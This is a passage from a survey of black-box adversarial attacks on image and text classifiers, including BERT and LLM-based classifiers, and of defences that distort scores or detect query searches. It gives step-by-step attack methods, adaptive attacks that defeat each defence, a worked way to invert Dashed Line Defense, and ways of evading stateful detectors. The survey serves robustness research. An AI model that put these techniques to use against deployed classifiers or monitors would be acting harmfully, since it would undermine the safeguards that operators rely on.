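The argument for withholding scores is that it makes attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) states that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, which an operator can look for. Rate limits increase the time these extra queries take. At the 1,800 requests per minute that Google allowed in 2019, Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack would take about six minutes with full scores and 25 hours with labels alone.

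But the classifier still makes mistakes when its scores are withheld, and RayS found them on nearly every ImageNet picture without using scores. Withholding scores also offers little protection when the attacker can query the model without restriction. *SoK* gives the example of an encrypted model running on the attacker's own hardware, where no operator can limit or watch the queries.

Returning only labels also makes the classifier less useful to honest users. Someone who sorts medical scans or reported photographs may want to accept confident labels automatically and send doubtful ones to a person, but a label alone doesn't distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99. Returning only the top score would preserve most of the scores' value to these users and make targeted attacks harder, but it would still give an untargeted attacker the number SimBA needs. Coarse bands such as "likely"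 and "very likely" would hide more from the attacker and might be precise enough for many users, although an attacker could still see the effect of a small change to an image whose score is near a boundary between bands.

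## Score-guided word and sentence changes against text classifiers

An attacker can darken a pixel in an image slightly and check whether the margin moved, but when replacing "film" with "movie", there is no halfway point to try. Readers can also see every word change, and a single word can reverse the meaning of a review. For these reasons, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, 2018) searched over word substitutions instead of following gradients.

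Most text attacks limit the attacker with similarity rules instead of a norm. These rules usually rely on embeddings, which represent each word or sentence as a list of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. Even if the rules allow only five substitutes per word, a 20-word review has 6²⁰ − 1 altered versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

Most of the targets classify topic, sentiment or inference. An inference classifier predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

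### Ranking words and replacing them

The standard score-guided attack on text is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested on several networks, including BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt into a classifier. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, submit what is left, and rank the words by how far the true class's score falls. Drop very common words such as "the".
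2. For the top-ranked word, find up to 50 substitutes with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Reject any that move the embedding of the whole sentence too far.
3. Submit the text with each remaining substitute. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the true class's score most, and go on to the next word.

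The ranking has an added term. If deleting a word changes the label from y to another class r, its importance is

[p(y) before − p(y) after] + [p(r) after − p(r) before]

If the label stays the same, only the first bracket counts. Suppose a news classifier with three classes correctly labels "Club shares fell after the defeat" as business. With invented scores, the deletions might give:

| Word deleted | Business | Sport | World | Importance |
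|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| shares | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27 |
| fell | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| after | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| defeat | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| club | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.12 |

Without the added term, "fell" would rank first. The term moves "shares" ahead because deleting "shares" changes the label to "sport". This reordering can happen only with three or more classes, because with two, a deletion that changes the label always lowers the true class's score more than one that doesn't.

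The attacker now tries substitutes for "shares". "Stocks" raises the business score to 0.52 and "stakes" lowers it to 0.44, so the attacker keeps "stakes". Replacing "fell" with "dropped" gives scores of (0.42, 0.40, 0.18), and replacing it with "slipped" gives (0.40, 0.43, 0.17). The classifier labels "Club stakes slipped after the defeat" as sport, and the attack ends after 11 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and four for the substitutes.

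The table shows Jin and colleagues' results against BERT. MR is a set of one-sentence movie reviews, IMDB and Yelp contain longer reviews, AG News has four topics, and SNLI is an inference dataset.

| Dataset | Mean length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
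| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

These figures correspond to success rates of about 85% to 96%. Whether an altered text fooled a model depended heavily on which model it was made to target. Two other networks still correctly classified about 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT.

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing the same share of words in random order. The classifier's accuracy on MR was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. Ranking made much less difference in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), where the random search could continue through the whole text. With substitutes from WordNet, a database of English synonyms, random search succeeded on 53.4% of MR reviews and deletion ranking on 54.0%. On a short text, ranking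 may therefore do more to limit the number of changes than to determine whether the attack eventually works.

### Populations and beams

TextFooler considers each word only once. Alzantot and colleagues' attack uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of 60 altered texts, much as their GenAttack does with images. In each child text, the attack replaces one randomly chosen word, using a separate language model to discard substitutes that don't fit the context.

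This search succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews while changing 14.7% of the words, and on 70% of SNLI examples, where it could alter only the second sentence, about nine words long. Jin and colleagues reported higher rates for TextFooler, 99.7% on IMDB and 95.8% on SNLI, but TextFooler's rules also allowed looser substitutes, so the higher rates may not mean that ranking is the better search. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran both searches on MR under TextFooler's rules. The population search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews with an average of 3,226 queries, and the greedy ranking succeeded on 91.1% with an average of 77.

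Yoo and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with more searches and three sources of substitutes. Beam search tries every allowed substitution at each step and keeps the best few texts, here eight. Particle swarm optimisation is another population method, which pulls each text towards the best ones found so far. The table gives success rates and mean queries per success for BERT on Yelp. (HowNet is a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units.)

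| Search | Nearby embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| Population search | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Beam search | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

The source of substitutes matters far more than the search method. Moving from embeddings to HowNet adds about 50 percentage points in every row, while the best search beats the one with the fewest queries by 5 to 21 points and uses over 100 times as many queries. Beam search usually did better than the population search with fewer queries.

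Newer population searches make the same trade-off. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, which reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for an earlier attack, BAE. GAversary used about twice as many queries as BAE (133 against 63) and changed more of the words (20.7% against 13.7%). On AG News, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 73.2%.

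### When labels alone do better

Attacks on image classifiers usually need fewer queries when they can use confidence scores, but the text attack TextFooler uses one query per word before it changes anything. Label-only text attacks often start by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restore as much of the original as they can. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested score-guided and label-only attacks against BERT with the same query limits.

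| Dataset | Query budget | TextFooler (scores) | LBA (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% |
| MR | 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% |
| Yelp | 600 | 80.1% | 99.6% |

At the larger budgets, LBA also changed fewer words than TextFooler (12.1% against 14.9% on MR, and 6.6% against 8.3% on Yelp). TextFooler's task was stricter because it rejects substitutes that alter the sentence embedding too much, while LBA's random start checks little beyond the part of speech. Even so, ranking words one by one seems a poor use of a small budget.

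### Rewriting whole sentences

An attacker can also rephrase the sentence. Paraphrases have no obvious order, so the attacker can't use the score for one to choose the next. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, solved this by searching over a distribution of rewrites. A language model compresses the sentence into a list of numbers, the attack adds random noise to them, and the model turns each noisy list back into a sentence. The attack then uses NES, the gradient estimator from the image attacks, to shift the average of the noise and lower the rewrites' logit margin. A penalty discourages rewrites that drift from the original meaning. With 20 rewrites in each of 50 rounds, an attack takes at most 1,000 queries.

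Moraffah and Liu also kept the same rewriting model and varied the feedback. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Feedback | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Scores steer the rewriting | 81.2% | 62.2% |
| Scores only pick the best rewrite | 77.3% | 52.3% |
| Labels only | 75.4% | 45.9% |
| None | 69.1% | 40.1% |

The scores clearly help, especially on the longer IMDB reviews. But in the last row, rewrites chosen without any feedback changed 69.1% of BERT's correct answers on AG News. BERT normally labels well over 90% of AG News correctly, so many of those rewrites may have lost the original topic. Moraffah and Liu measured similarity and grammar with software, which can't rule this out.

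### The objection that the meaning changes

Morris and colleagues raised this problem for word substitution. In one of TextFooler's successes, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and a human reader might well do the same.

People rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the population search's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the population search's had more errors than the originals.

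Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. They raised the minimum similarity for words and sentences to levels at which people generally agreed that the meaning survived, and rejected substitutions that added grammatical errors. BERT became much harder to fool. (MultiNLI is an inference dataset with more varied sources than SNLI.)

| Dataset | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules |
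|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity rule caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it alone brought success on MR back up to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

One reply is that an adversarial example needs to keep its true label, not its exact meaning. A story about Melbourne is still sports news if the attacker changes the city to Sydney. Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of volunteers' answers on altered IMDB reviews matched the original sentiment, and Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on MR and 85% on SNLI. In natural language inference, small changes in meaning are more likely to change the label. If the first sentence mentions a kid, changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" in the second does so.

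Newer evidence suggests that altered texts keep their original sentiment more often when they are long. Ten volunteers labelled texts that Guo and colleagues had altered with LBA, and got 90.6% right on the long IMDB reviews but only 70.4% on the one-sentence MR reviews. Two or three substitutions may remove most of the sentiment from a review that short.

Better substitutes might also answer the objection. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% with at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, but acknowledges that some of its substitutes aren't synonyms. Automatic checks are only partly reassuring because many of them are models that an attack can also fool, as *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out.

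The strict rules also exclude many good paraphrases. The 5% to 15% success rates therefore apply only to one narrow kind of change, and an attacker who could write careful paraphrases might do better. Some attackers don't need fluent text, so the right rules depend on who will read the result. But the original rates of 85% to 95% don't reliably estimate how often BERT misclassifies a text whose meaning is intact.

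### Classifiers built from large language models

A large language model can classify text without special training. The user supplies an instruction and the text, and software maps the model's answer to a class (*From Insight to Exploit*, 2025). Many such systems return no scores, so Formento, Foo and Ng asked the model for them in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025). For sentiment and news topics, they had the model make 20 guesses, then rate its confidence in each on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". Adding up the ratings for each class gives a rough score vector, which guides substitutions in up to five randomly chosen words.

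| Target | Task | Guided by stated confidence | Best label-only rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Sentiment | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | News topic | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Sentiment | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | News topic | 38.3% | 26.4% |

The stated confidence helped in every row, and successful attacks averaged only 25 to 43 queries. The attack success rates are far below TextFooler's on BERT, but the five-word cap and coarse scores account for some of the gap. The models were also weak news classifiers before the attacks, with 62% and 66% accuracy.

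Success rates rise again under looser rules. Guo and colleagues' label-only attack, with 50 queries per review, succeeded on 89.6% of MR reviews against LLaMA 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against a version of GPT-4o. On Yelp, with 200 queries, it succeeded on 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%. The attack on GPT-4o changed about a fifth of the words. In a separate check, GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of the MR texts that LBA had altered to fool BERT, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. For some of the successful attacks on short reviews, the new label is probably a reasonable reading of the altered text.

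The older success rates therefore can't be used as a general figure for these classifiers. Published rates range from 18% to 97% depending on the rules, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models may be harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a gradient-based attack on IMDB classifiers succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. On spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another that was less than a fiftieth of its size.

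## Defences that distort scores or detect searches, and the attacks on them

Withholding scores slows a search down but also deprives honest users of useful information. Two other kinds of defence let a classifier's operator keep returning scores. One distorts the scores so that they no longer show an attacker which changes to an input help the attack. The other looks for the long run of similar queries that a search produces. Most distorting defences wrap an existing classifier, so the operator doesn't have to retrain it.

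### Random noise

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add random noise to every input before classifying it. When an attacker submits an image x, the classifier scores x + νv, where v is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn anew for each query, and ν sets the strength of the noise. The same image therefore gets slightly different scores each time.

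Suppose the cat picture has a true margin of 0.42 and a candidate has a better one, 0.40. If the noise shifts the readings to 0.39 and 0.41, the attacker discards the better image. A reading that is too low can mislead the search for longer. If an image with a true margin of 0.42 gets a reading of 0.35, a search that stores 0.35 as its best result will probably reject later images with true margins of 0.40 or 0.38.

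The defender's noise matters most when the attacker's steps are small. Qin and colleagues express this as ν/μ, the ratio of the noise size to the step size. If NES moves each value by about 0.001 and the noise is 20 times larger, the difference between two score readings is mostly noise. When ν and μ were both 0.01, NES succeeded on almost every CIFAR-10 image. But increasing μ too far makes the gradient estimate cruder. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

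Qin and colleagues also prove that the chance of misjudging a candidate is at most 2Lν√d / |h|, where L is the steepest slope of the objective, d is the number of values in the image and h is the true change in the objective. More noise (a larger ν) raises this upper bound. But an upper bound on the attacker's mistakes can't guarantee any protection, and Fu and colleagues object that the analysis needed lower bounds.

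The noise also lowers accuracy. With ν = 0.02, it fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 74.9% to 73.0% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. After further training on noisy images, the CIFAR-10 network kept 92.4% accuracy at ν = 0.05. Square Attack then failed on 37.8% of images, compared with 11.6% with the weaker noise and no extra training.

A related defence adds noise to the logits instead of the image. This is simpler, but it can still change the predicted label when the top two classes have similar scores. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that this noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 2.2 percentage points.

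### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker can counter random noise by submitting the same image several times and averaging the scores, which researchers call expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging k scores divides the typical error by √k, so ten scores cut it to about a third and 100 cut it to a tenth.

If the defender adds noise to the logits, the average output over repeated queries on the same image approaches the true logits. With noise added to the image instead, the average approaches the mean score over noisy copies of the image. This mean is not quite the true score, but it can still guide a search, because NES uses the same kind of smoothed objective.

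Qin and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether averaging over repeated queries overcomes input noise with ν = 0.02. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image, including repeats. The table shows how often the attacks failed.

| Attack | One reading | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
| Bandits | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
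| NES | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Averaging repeated queries halved Square Attack's failures. Square Attack needs few queries, so it can repeat them without exhausting its budget. NES already uses dozens of queries for each gradient estimate, and repeating them leaves too few steps. With ten times the query budget, averaging ten readings of each score reduced NES's failure rate to 69.1%.

*Random Logit Scaling* reports that output noise has the same weakness. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with up to 1,000 candidates per image, averaging ten readings raised Square Attack's success rate from 56.5% to 69.9% against output noise and from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise with ν = 0.01.

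### Reversing the slope of the margin

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, propose a deterministic defence called AAA. Most searches keep whatever change lowers the reported margin, so AAA makes the reported margin rise when the true margin falls. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help the attacker, because there is no randomness to average out.

Reversing the whole scale would make confident predictions look doubtful, so AAA divides the possible logit margins into intervals and reverses each one separately. With the default interval of 6, the linear version (AAA-linear) turns a true margin L into

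reported margin = 2 × (start of the interval) + 6 − L

For the lowest interval, which runs from 0 to 6, this is just 6 − L:

| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 |

Suppose the attacker holds an image with a true margin of 4 and sees a reading of 2. The attacker discards a candidate that lowers the true margin to 3, because its reading rises to 3, and keeps one that raises the true margin to 5, because its reading falls to 1. The search therefore moves towards a true margin of 6, away from the decision boundary. It can escape only if a single change is large enough to jump to a lower interval or change the label.

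The reported margin never falls below zero while the true margin is positive, so the label stays the same. AAA also tries to improve calibration, which means matching the scores to the classifier's actual accuracy, so that 80% of predictions with a score of 0.80 are correct. For each query, a short optimisation adjusts the logits towards both the misleading margin and a better-calibrated top score.

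Chen and colleagues report that their defence kept a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 at 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence, kept 67.44%.

An attacker who suspects AAA-linear can simply look for images that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues therefore also designed AAA-sine, which bends the reported margin into a wave. In the lowest interval it is

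reported margin = L − 4.2 × sin[π(L − 3)/3]

As the true margin falls from 6 to 4.5, the reading falls from 6 to 0.3. It then climbs to 5.7 as the true margin falls to 1.5, and drops again as the image approaches the boundary. An attacker who always lowers the reading gets stuck near a true margin of 4.5, and one who always raises it also gets stuck.

### Switching direction when the search stalls

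In 2026, two groups published the same counterattack. The attacker lowers the reported margin until a set number of candidates in a row bring no improvement, then tries to raise it, and switches back after the next such run. Against AAA-sine, an attacker might lower the reported margin until the true margin reaches about 4.5, raise it until the true margin reaches about 1.5, then lower it again until the label changes.

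The attack is slower than this suggests. At a low point on the wave, both better and worse images have higher readings, so the search sometimes goes back to worse images. *Random Logit Scaling*, which calls the method the Pendulum attack, tested it against AAA-sine on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Success rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the successful attacks averaged 2,946 queries instead of 115.

Fu and colleagues' attack switched direction after 23 consecutive failures. On an ImageNet WideResNet-50, this cut accuracy under AAA-linear from 73.4% to 22.2%, and under AAA-sine from 52.4% to 36.8%. AAA-linear had looked like the stronger defence before the attack was adapted. An attacker who knows that AAA-linear's interval is 6 can also easily recover the true margin by applying the same formula to the reported one.

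### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead both attackers who lower the reading and those who raise it. Like AAA, it divides margins into intervals of 6, but it then cuts each interval into 50 narrow strips, which alternate between two formulas. With L measured from the start of the interval, the default settings give

upper formula: reported margin = start + 1.8 + 0.7 × L

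lower formula: reported margin = start + 1.8 − 0.3 × L

On the upper formula, a better image gets a lower reading. On the lower formula, a better image gets a higher one. Here are four images from the lowest interval, each closer to the boundary than the last:

| True margin | Formula | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | Lower | 0.60 |
| 3.90 | Upper | 4.53 |
| 3.75 | Lower | 0.68 |
| 3.66 | Upper | 4.36 |

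An attacker who has the first image and seeks a lower reading will reject the other three. Seeking higher readings doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker soon reaches images whose readings come from the upper formula, where a higher reading means a worse image.

Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who keeps only changes that lower the reported margin will almost never succeed. For example, if the true margin starts at 6 or more and no single change moves it by as much as 0.5, the chance of success is at most 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. The proof covers a version that picks one of the two formulas at random for each query. In the experiments, ordinary Square Attack still succeeded against the fixed version on 27.7% of images, so the conditions can't hold for many of them. Some images probably start closer to the boundary, and Square Attack's early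 squares are large.

The next table gives the WideResNet-50's accuracy under attack, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. All the attacks try the same kinds of squares and differ only in which candidates they keep.

| Which candidates the attacker keeps | Undefended | Input noise (ν = 0.02) | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower readings only | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
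| Lower or higher readings, switching at each stall | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Lower readings, plus half of the others | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line's lowest accuracy under attack is 60.9%, higher than the lowest for any other defence in the table. Fu and colleagues conclude that it gives the strongest protection against adaptive attacks. But the 60.9% comes from simulated annealing, which often accepts worse images early on and becomes stricter later. This attack is weak, leaving even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy, so it may not test the defence well.

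The annealing settings explain much of this. At the start, the attacker has a 96% chance of accepting an image whose margin is a full logit worse, and after 500 steps the chance is still about 84%. For much of the run, the search barely uses the scores, so distorting them makes little difference. In a similar test with an L2 budget, the transformer MaxViT-T kept 81.5% accuracy with Dashed Line and 81.6% without it.

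An attacker who knows the settings could also reverse the formulas, a more direct attack that Fu and colleagues did not test. Within an interval, readings from the lower formula are at most 1.8 above the start and readings from the upper formula are at least 1.8 above it, so the attacker can tell which formula produced a reading and solve for the true margin. A reading of 0.60 must come from a true margin of (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.00, and a reading of 4.53 from (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.90. Dashed Line therefore seems to depend on keeping its settings secret, or on returning scores too coarse for this calculation.

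Fu and colleagues advise against using the random version, because an attacker could submit an image repeatedly until both readings appeared. With equal odds this takes three queries on average. (They give five, apparently through a slip in the formula.)

### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number, m, and draws a new m for every query. This never changes the order of the classes, so the label stays the same. But the margin can change enormously. Suppose the cat picture has logits of (3, 2, 0):

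| Multiplier | Cat | Dog | Fox | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 0.215 |
| 1 (undefended) | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00000 | 0.9999 |

An attacker who sees the margin fall from 0.9999 to 0.215 can't tell whether the image improved or the multiplier shrank.

*Random Logit Scaling* tests multipliers drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 10 and from 0.5 to 1,000. With 10,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the wider range reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 48.5%, and SignHunter's from 100% to 21.4%. The Square Attacks that still succeeded averaged only 14 queries. The defence probably stops the search almost at once, because one small multiplier produces a score that later images almost never beat. The remaining successes would then be mostly images on which the first few random patterns fool the model anyway.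 Without a defence, half of the images in Andriushchenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 test needed at most 11 queries.

Averaging helps the attacker less than it does against noise, at least with few repeats. These are Square Attack's success rates on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Defence | One reading | Average of 10 | Average of 25 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (ν = 0.01) | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
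| Output noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

The first two columns of results come from 2,000 images and the last two from 1,000, so comparisons across columns are rough. The wider range still looks very strong against ten readings, the most used in the main results, but much weaker against 25.

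An attacker may not need to average, because multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the difference of logits ratio unchanged. For logits of (3, 2, 0), the gap between first and second place is 1 and the gap between first and third is 3, so the ratio is a third. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the gaps 10 and 30, and the ratio is still a third.

The defence tested in *Random Logit Scaling* returns the scaled logits, so one query would give the attacker the exact ratio between two logit gaps, which scaling doesn't change. The paper argues that the method protects against score-based attacks in general because it corrupts the scores they all rely on, but the only adaptive attack it tests is averaging. Returning rounded probabilities would hide the ratio whenever the multiplier was large. A two-class model would also be safer in this respect, because it has only one gap and therefore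 no ratio to recover.

The scaling also makes the scores less useful to honest users. With the wider range, about 99% of multipliers are above 10, so almost every prediction looks certain. On CIFAR-10 the scores changed little on average, but only because the network was already very confident about most images. The network's calibration error rose from 0.027 to 0.045, while AAA-sine reduced it to 0.022. *Random Logit Scaling* recommends the method mainly for services whose users care more about the top label than about accurate confidence.

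### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues' defence, Gradient Confusion, computes a separate distortion for each image. It uses the model's Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of each input value on each logit, to calculate the gradient an attacker could estimate from the returned scores. It then adjusts the scores so that this gradient points away from the true one. The adjustment is meant to keep the total change in the probabilities within 0.5, and a final correction restores the top label if necessary. On ImageNet, the defence directly adjusts the scores of only 20 of the 1,000 classes. It makes each query take about 15% longer.

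The defence is deterministic, so averaging repeated queries can't remove it. Javeri and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the attacker's error rate, which the analysis of input noise lacked. If the revealed gradient is at an angle θ to the true one, the attacker misjudges at least a fraction θ/180° of very small random steps. For an angle of 50°, that is at least about 28% of them.

An attacker who follows a gradient that is 50° off still makes progress, because only an angle above 90° leads away from the boundary. For ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°. For ten CIFAR-10 images, it stayed around 25° to 28°, which corresponds to mistakes on about 15% of steps. NES often succeeds with estimates almost 90° off, but its errors are random and largely cancel over many steps, whereas the errors measured here may persist.

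The angles alone therefore don't seem to explain why the defence works as well as it does. Another possible explanation is that the scores jump between neighbouring images, so the search gets stuck after one low reading. On CIFAR-10, successful Square Attack runs averaged only 11 queries, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

With 1,000 queries per image, the L-infinity version of Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images against Gradient Confusion, compared with 43.4% against AAA-sine and 47.3% against Random Logit Scaling with multipliers up to 10. But on the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded more often against Gradient Confusion (33.8% of images) than against AAA-sine (26.7%).

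Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16, one that averaged ten readings and one that switched direction after ten failures.

| Defence | Averaging | Switching direction | Stronger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Gradient Confusion has the best result in the last column, but the limit of 1,000 queries makes this an easy test for the defence. An attacker who averages ten readings per image can try only 100 images. Switching direction is also slow, and its successes against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 took nearly 3,000 queries on average. The 30.1% figure also understates the worst case, because ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against Gradient Confusion on the same network, which narrows the defence's lead over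 the other two.

Gradient Confusion also distorted the scores more than the other defences did. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes in an image's class probabilities summed to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling, 0.28 for AAA-sine and 0.11 for input noise. A sum of 0.58 means that 29% of the total probability moved from some classes to others. The average exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the scores after adjusting them.

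### Attackers who stop trusting the scores

None of the three 2026 defences stops label-only attacks. They are designed to leave the label unchanged, so the decision boundary stays where it was. An attacker who finds the scores unreliable can ignore them and use only the labels.

The label-only attack RayS fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on almost every image, while Random Logit Scaling limited Square Attack to just under half of the images with the same L-infinity budget and query limit. The two experiments used different samples of images, but they suggest that an attacker could get around most of that protection by switching to labels, which would take a few hundred queries. This weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that label-only attacks are a limited threat because they need so many queries.

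Attackers can also get around these defences by using a surrogate model. Both Qin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues exclude such attacks, arguing that attackers can rarely get suitable training data. But an attacker with a good surrogate can rely less on the target's scores, as Cheng and colleagues' attack on a randomised network showed.

Distorting the scores may be more useful when the classifier is already harder to fool. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues' best version of Square Attack failed on 15.9% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and on 38.6% once they added input noise. The noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 61.6% to 58.2%.

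### Detecting a search from its queries

A search usually submits many versions of the same image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this pattern. These detectors are called stateful because they remember earlier queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes their common parts: a program that reduces each image to a compact summary, a store of past summaries, and a threshold for how similar two summaries can be before the detector raises an alarm.

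Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a neural network to summarise each query so that altered copies of the same picture would have similar summaries. Their detector measured the distance from each new query's summary to the most similar earlier ones. It easily detected the leading attacks of the time when they had not been modified to evade detection.

*Blacklight* (2020) argues that this detector is hard to scale because training the similarity network is complicated and comparing queries takes a lot of computation. The detector also cleared its memory after each alarm, so it caught only a small share of the queries in a long attack. An attacker with several accounts could continue the attack.

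Blacklight compares queries using fingerprints instead of a neural network. It rounds the pixel values, divides the image into short stretches and uses a hash function to turn each stretch into a short code. Identical stretches always give the same code. Blacklight compares a selection of these codes, the image's fingerprint, with those from all users' earlier queries and raises an alarm if too many match.

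If a stateful defence divides the cat picture into 100 stretches and a new square touches eight of them, the other 92 still match the previous query. Two unrelated photographs would be very unlikely to match that closely. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* reports that such defences have cut the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

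Unlike the three score-distorting defences of 2026, detection also works against label-only attacks, because these too submit many similar images. Detection can also support the score-distorting defences. An attacker who averages 25 readings has to submit the same image 25 times, and *Random Logit Scaling* points out that this repetition makes an attack easier to detect.

### Disguised queries and false alarms

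The main weakness of these detectors is that their measure of similarity may differ from the classifier's. An attacker can try to change each query so that the detector's summary of it changes but the classifier's answer hardly does. Chen, Carlini and Wagner identified this problem themselves and called the general strategy query blinding. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that later attacks adjust the direction and size of each change to keep queries just below the alarm threshold.

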